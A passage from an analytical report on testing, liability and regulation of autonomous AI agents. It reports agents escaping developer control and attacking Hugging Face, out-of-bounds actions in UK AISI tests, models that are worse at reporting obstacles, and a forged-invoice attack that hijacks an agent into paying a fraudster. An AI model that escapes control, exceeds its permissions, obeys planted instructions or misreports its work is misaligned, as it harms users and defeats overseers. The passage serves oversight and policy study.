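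For long tasks, a test needs to change the agent's permissions partway through and leave old information in its memory. OpenAI did this with dots, in sequences of up to twelve tasks. The rate of violations rose with sequence length, and a user who hands over ten errands a day will pass twelve on the second day. Longer tests take a lot of running time. By the 3/n rule, showing that fewer than one sequence in 100 goes wrong takes about 300 sequences without a failure. If simulating a month of errands takes ten hours, 300 simulations would take 3,000 hours, and the developer would have to repeat them for each new model.

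Another difficulty is that there are too many combinations of services to test them all. OpenAI's simulated workplace combines several services, which is better than testing them one by one, but dots can connect to more than 4,000 applications, which makes nearly eight million possible pairs. Testers could start with pairs in which one application brings in strangers' text and the other can pay, publish or delete. They should also inspect the final state of every system, because in the forged-invoice attack each step looks permissible and the damage is an account number left in a script.

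Testing what an agent does while its user is away means leaving its questions unanswered. UK AISI came close to this in simulated hacking exercises where GPT-6 Astra sometimes received only automated replies. A good test of a dot that starts its own tasks would also measure how often it starts something unwanted and how much it completes before the user returns. OpenAI's tests of dots cover parts of this, such as whether the automated reviewer stops unauthorised actions, but its published results don't appear to include these measurements.

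Contact with other agents is the least developed area. OpenAI's message-board test covers one setting, and its measurements leave out agents that work for the same user in the same Codex harness. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain why these cases differ. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can change or stop any of them. When several organisations share a platform, they need agreed rules. On the open internet, no one is in charge, and the agents may have had no earlier contact with one another.

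A developer can reproduce the first of these settings in a laboratory, but in the third, the other agents may run on models released after the test. Results also go out of date quickly. The GPT-6.2 models that followed Astra in November were worse at reporting known obstacles, and such reporting matters most when nobody is watching the work.

### Who answers for the harm

Several parties could have prevented the loss in the forged-invoice case. The Frontier Model Forum calls this shared responsibility. The term fairly describes who can act, but it doesn't establish who pays for the loss. The Forum is a group of AI developers, so it has an interest in stressing other parties' responsibility.

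Since January 2026, a company or person in California that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was more at fault.

New EU product-liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The rules cover the destruction of personal data but not purely financial loss. Someone whose agent deleted the family photographs might therefore have a claim against its maker, while the firm that paid $5,400 to a fraudster would have to seek compensation another way.

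On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" rather than a case of rogue AI, on the grounds that OpenAI had removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack.

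Bonta relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27. He wants court orders to stop the practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, but orders to stop the practices could matter more than the money.

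OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His first point has some merit, since most of the out-of-bounds actions in UK AISI's July tests came from an Anthropic model. But it may not help OpenAI much, because the more widely laboratories knew about the problem, the easier it is to argue that the attack was foreseeable.

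The court has not yet ruled on any of this. Even a clear victory for California would not settle how to divide blame in ordinary products, because in July OpenAI was the developer, the deploying company and the user. A case about a hijacked dot would be harder because the user chose its permissions, OpenAI supplied the model and harness, and another company may have made the tool that let the attacker in.

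### Binding levels or voluntary rules

Some researchers want legal duties to rise with an agent's autonomy level. Feng and colleagues' certificates could be a basis for this, and Mitchell and colleagues would rule out the highest level. The best argument for binding rules is that people who never chose to use an agent bear part of the risk. Voluntary schemes also depend on companies that compete to offer agents that need less attention. A duty based on autonomy level would at least apply before anyone knew what customers would use the agent for, a case the EU's list handles poorly.

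Opponents can argue that autonomy levels are too unstable to base legal duties on, because the same agent gets different ratings on different scales and changing one setting alters them. A calculator that runs all day would face heavy duties, but an agent with access to a whole bank account could avoid them if it had an approval button. Anthropic opposes requiring approval for every action, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through may create an "illusion of oversight".

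Rules based on use focus effort where people are most likely to get hurt, such as in hiring and lending, and voluntary guidance can change as fast as the products. But whether to base rules on use or on autonomy level is a separate choice from whether to make them binding. The AI Act's oversight duty is binding and based mainly on use, while Reavis's grid is voluntary and based partly on levels. Both approaches also have trouble with the invoice agent, which has an ordinary use and a moderate level of autonomy but can still move money.

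An agent's authority may be a better trigger for binding duties. A law could require an independent check before an agent pays a new recipient or deletes the only copy of someone's data, whatever the agent's purpose and rating. Inspectors could check compliance using the agent's credentials and logs. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* reports that the ICO considers organisations able to control which actions an agent may take and which information it can access, now and for the foreseeable future. Measuring authority isn't simple, because a regulator would have to count everything the agent can reach, including accounts it could enter through password-reset emails.
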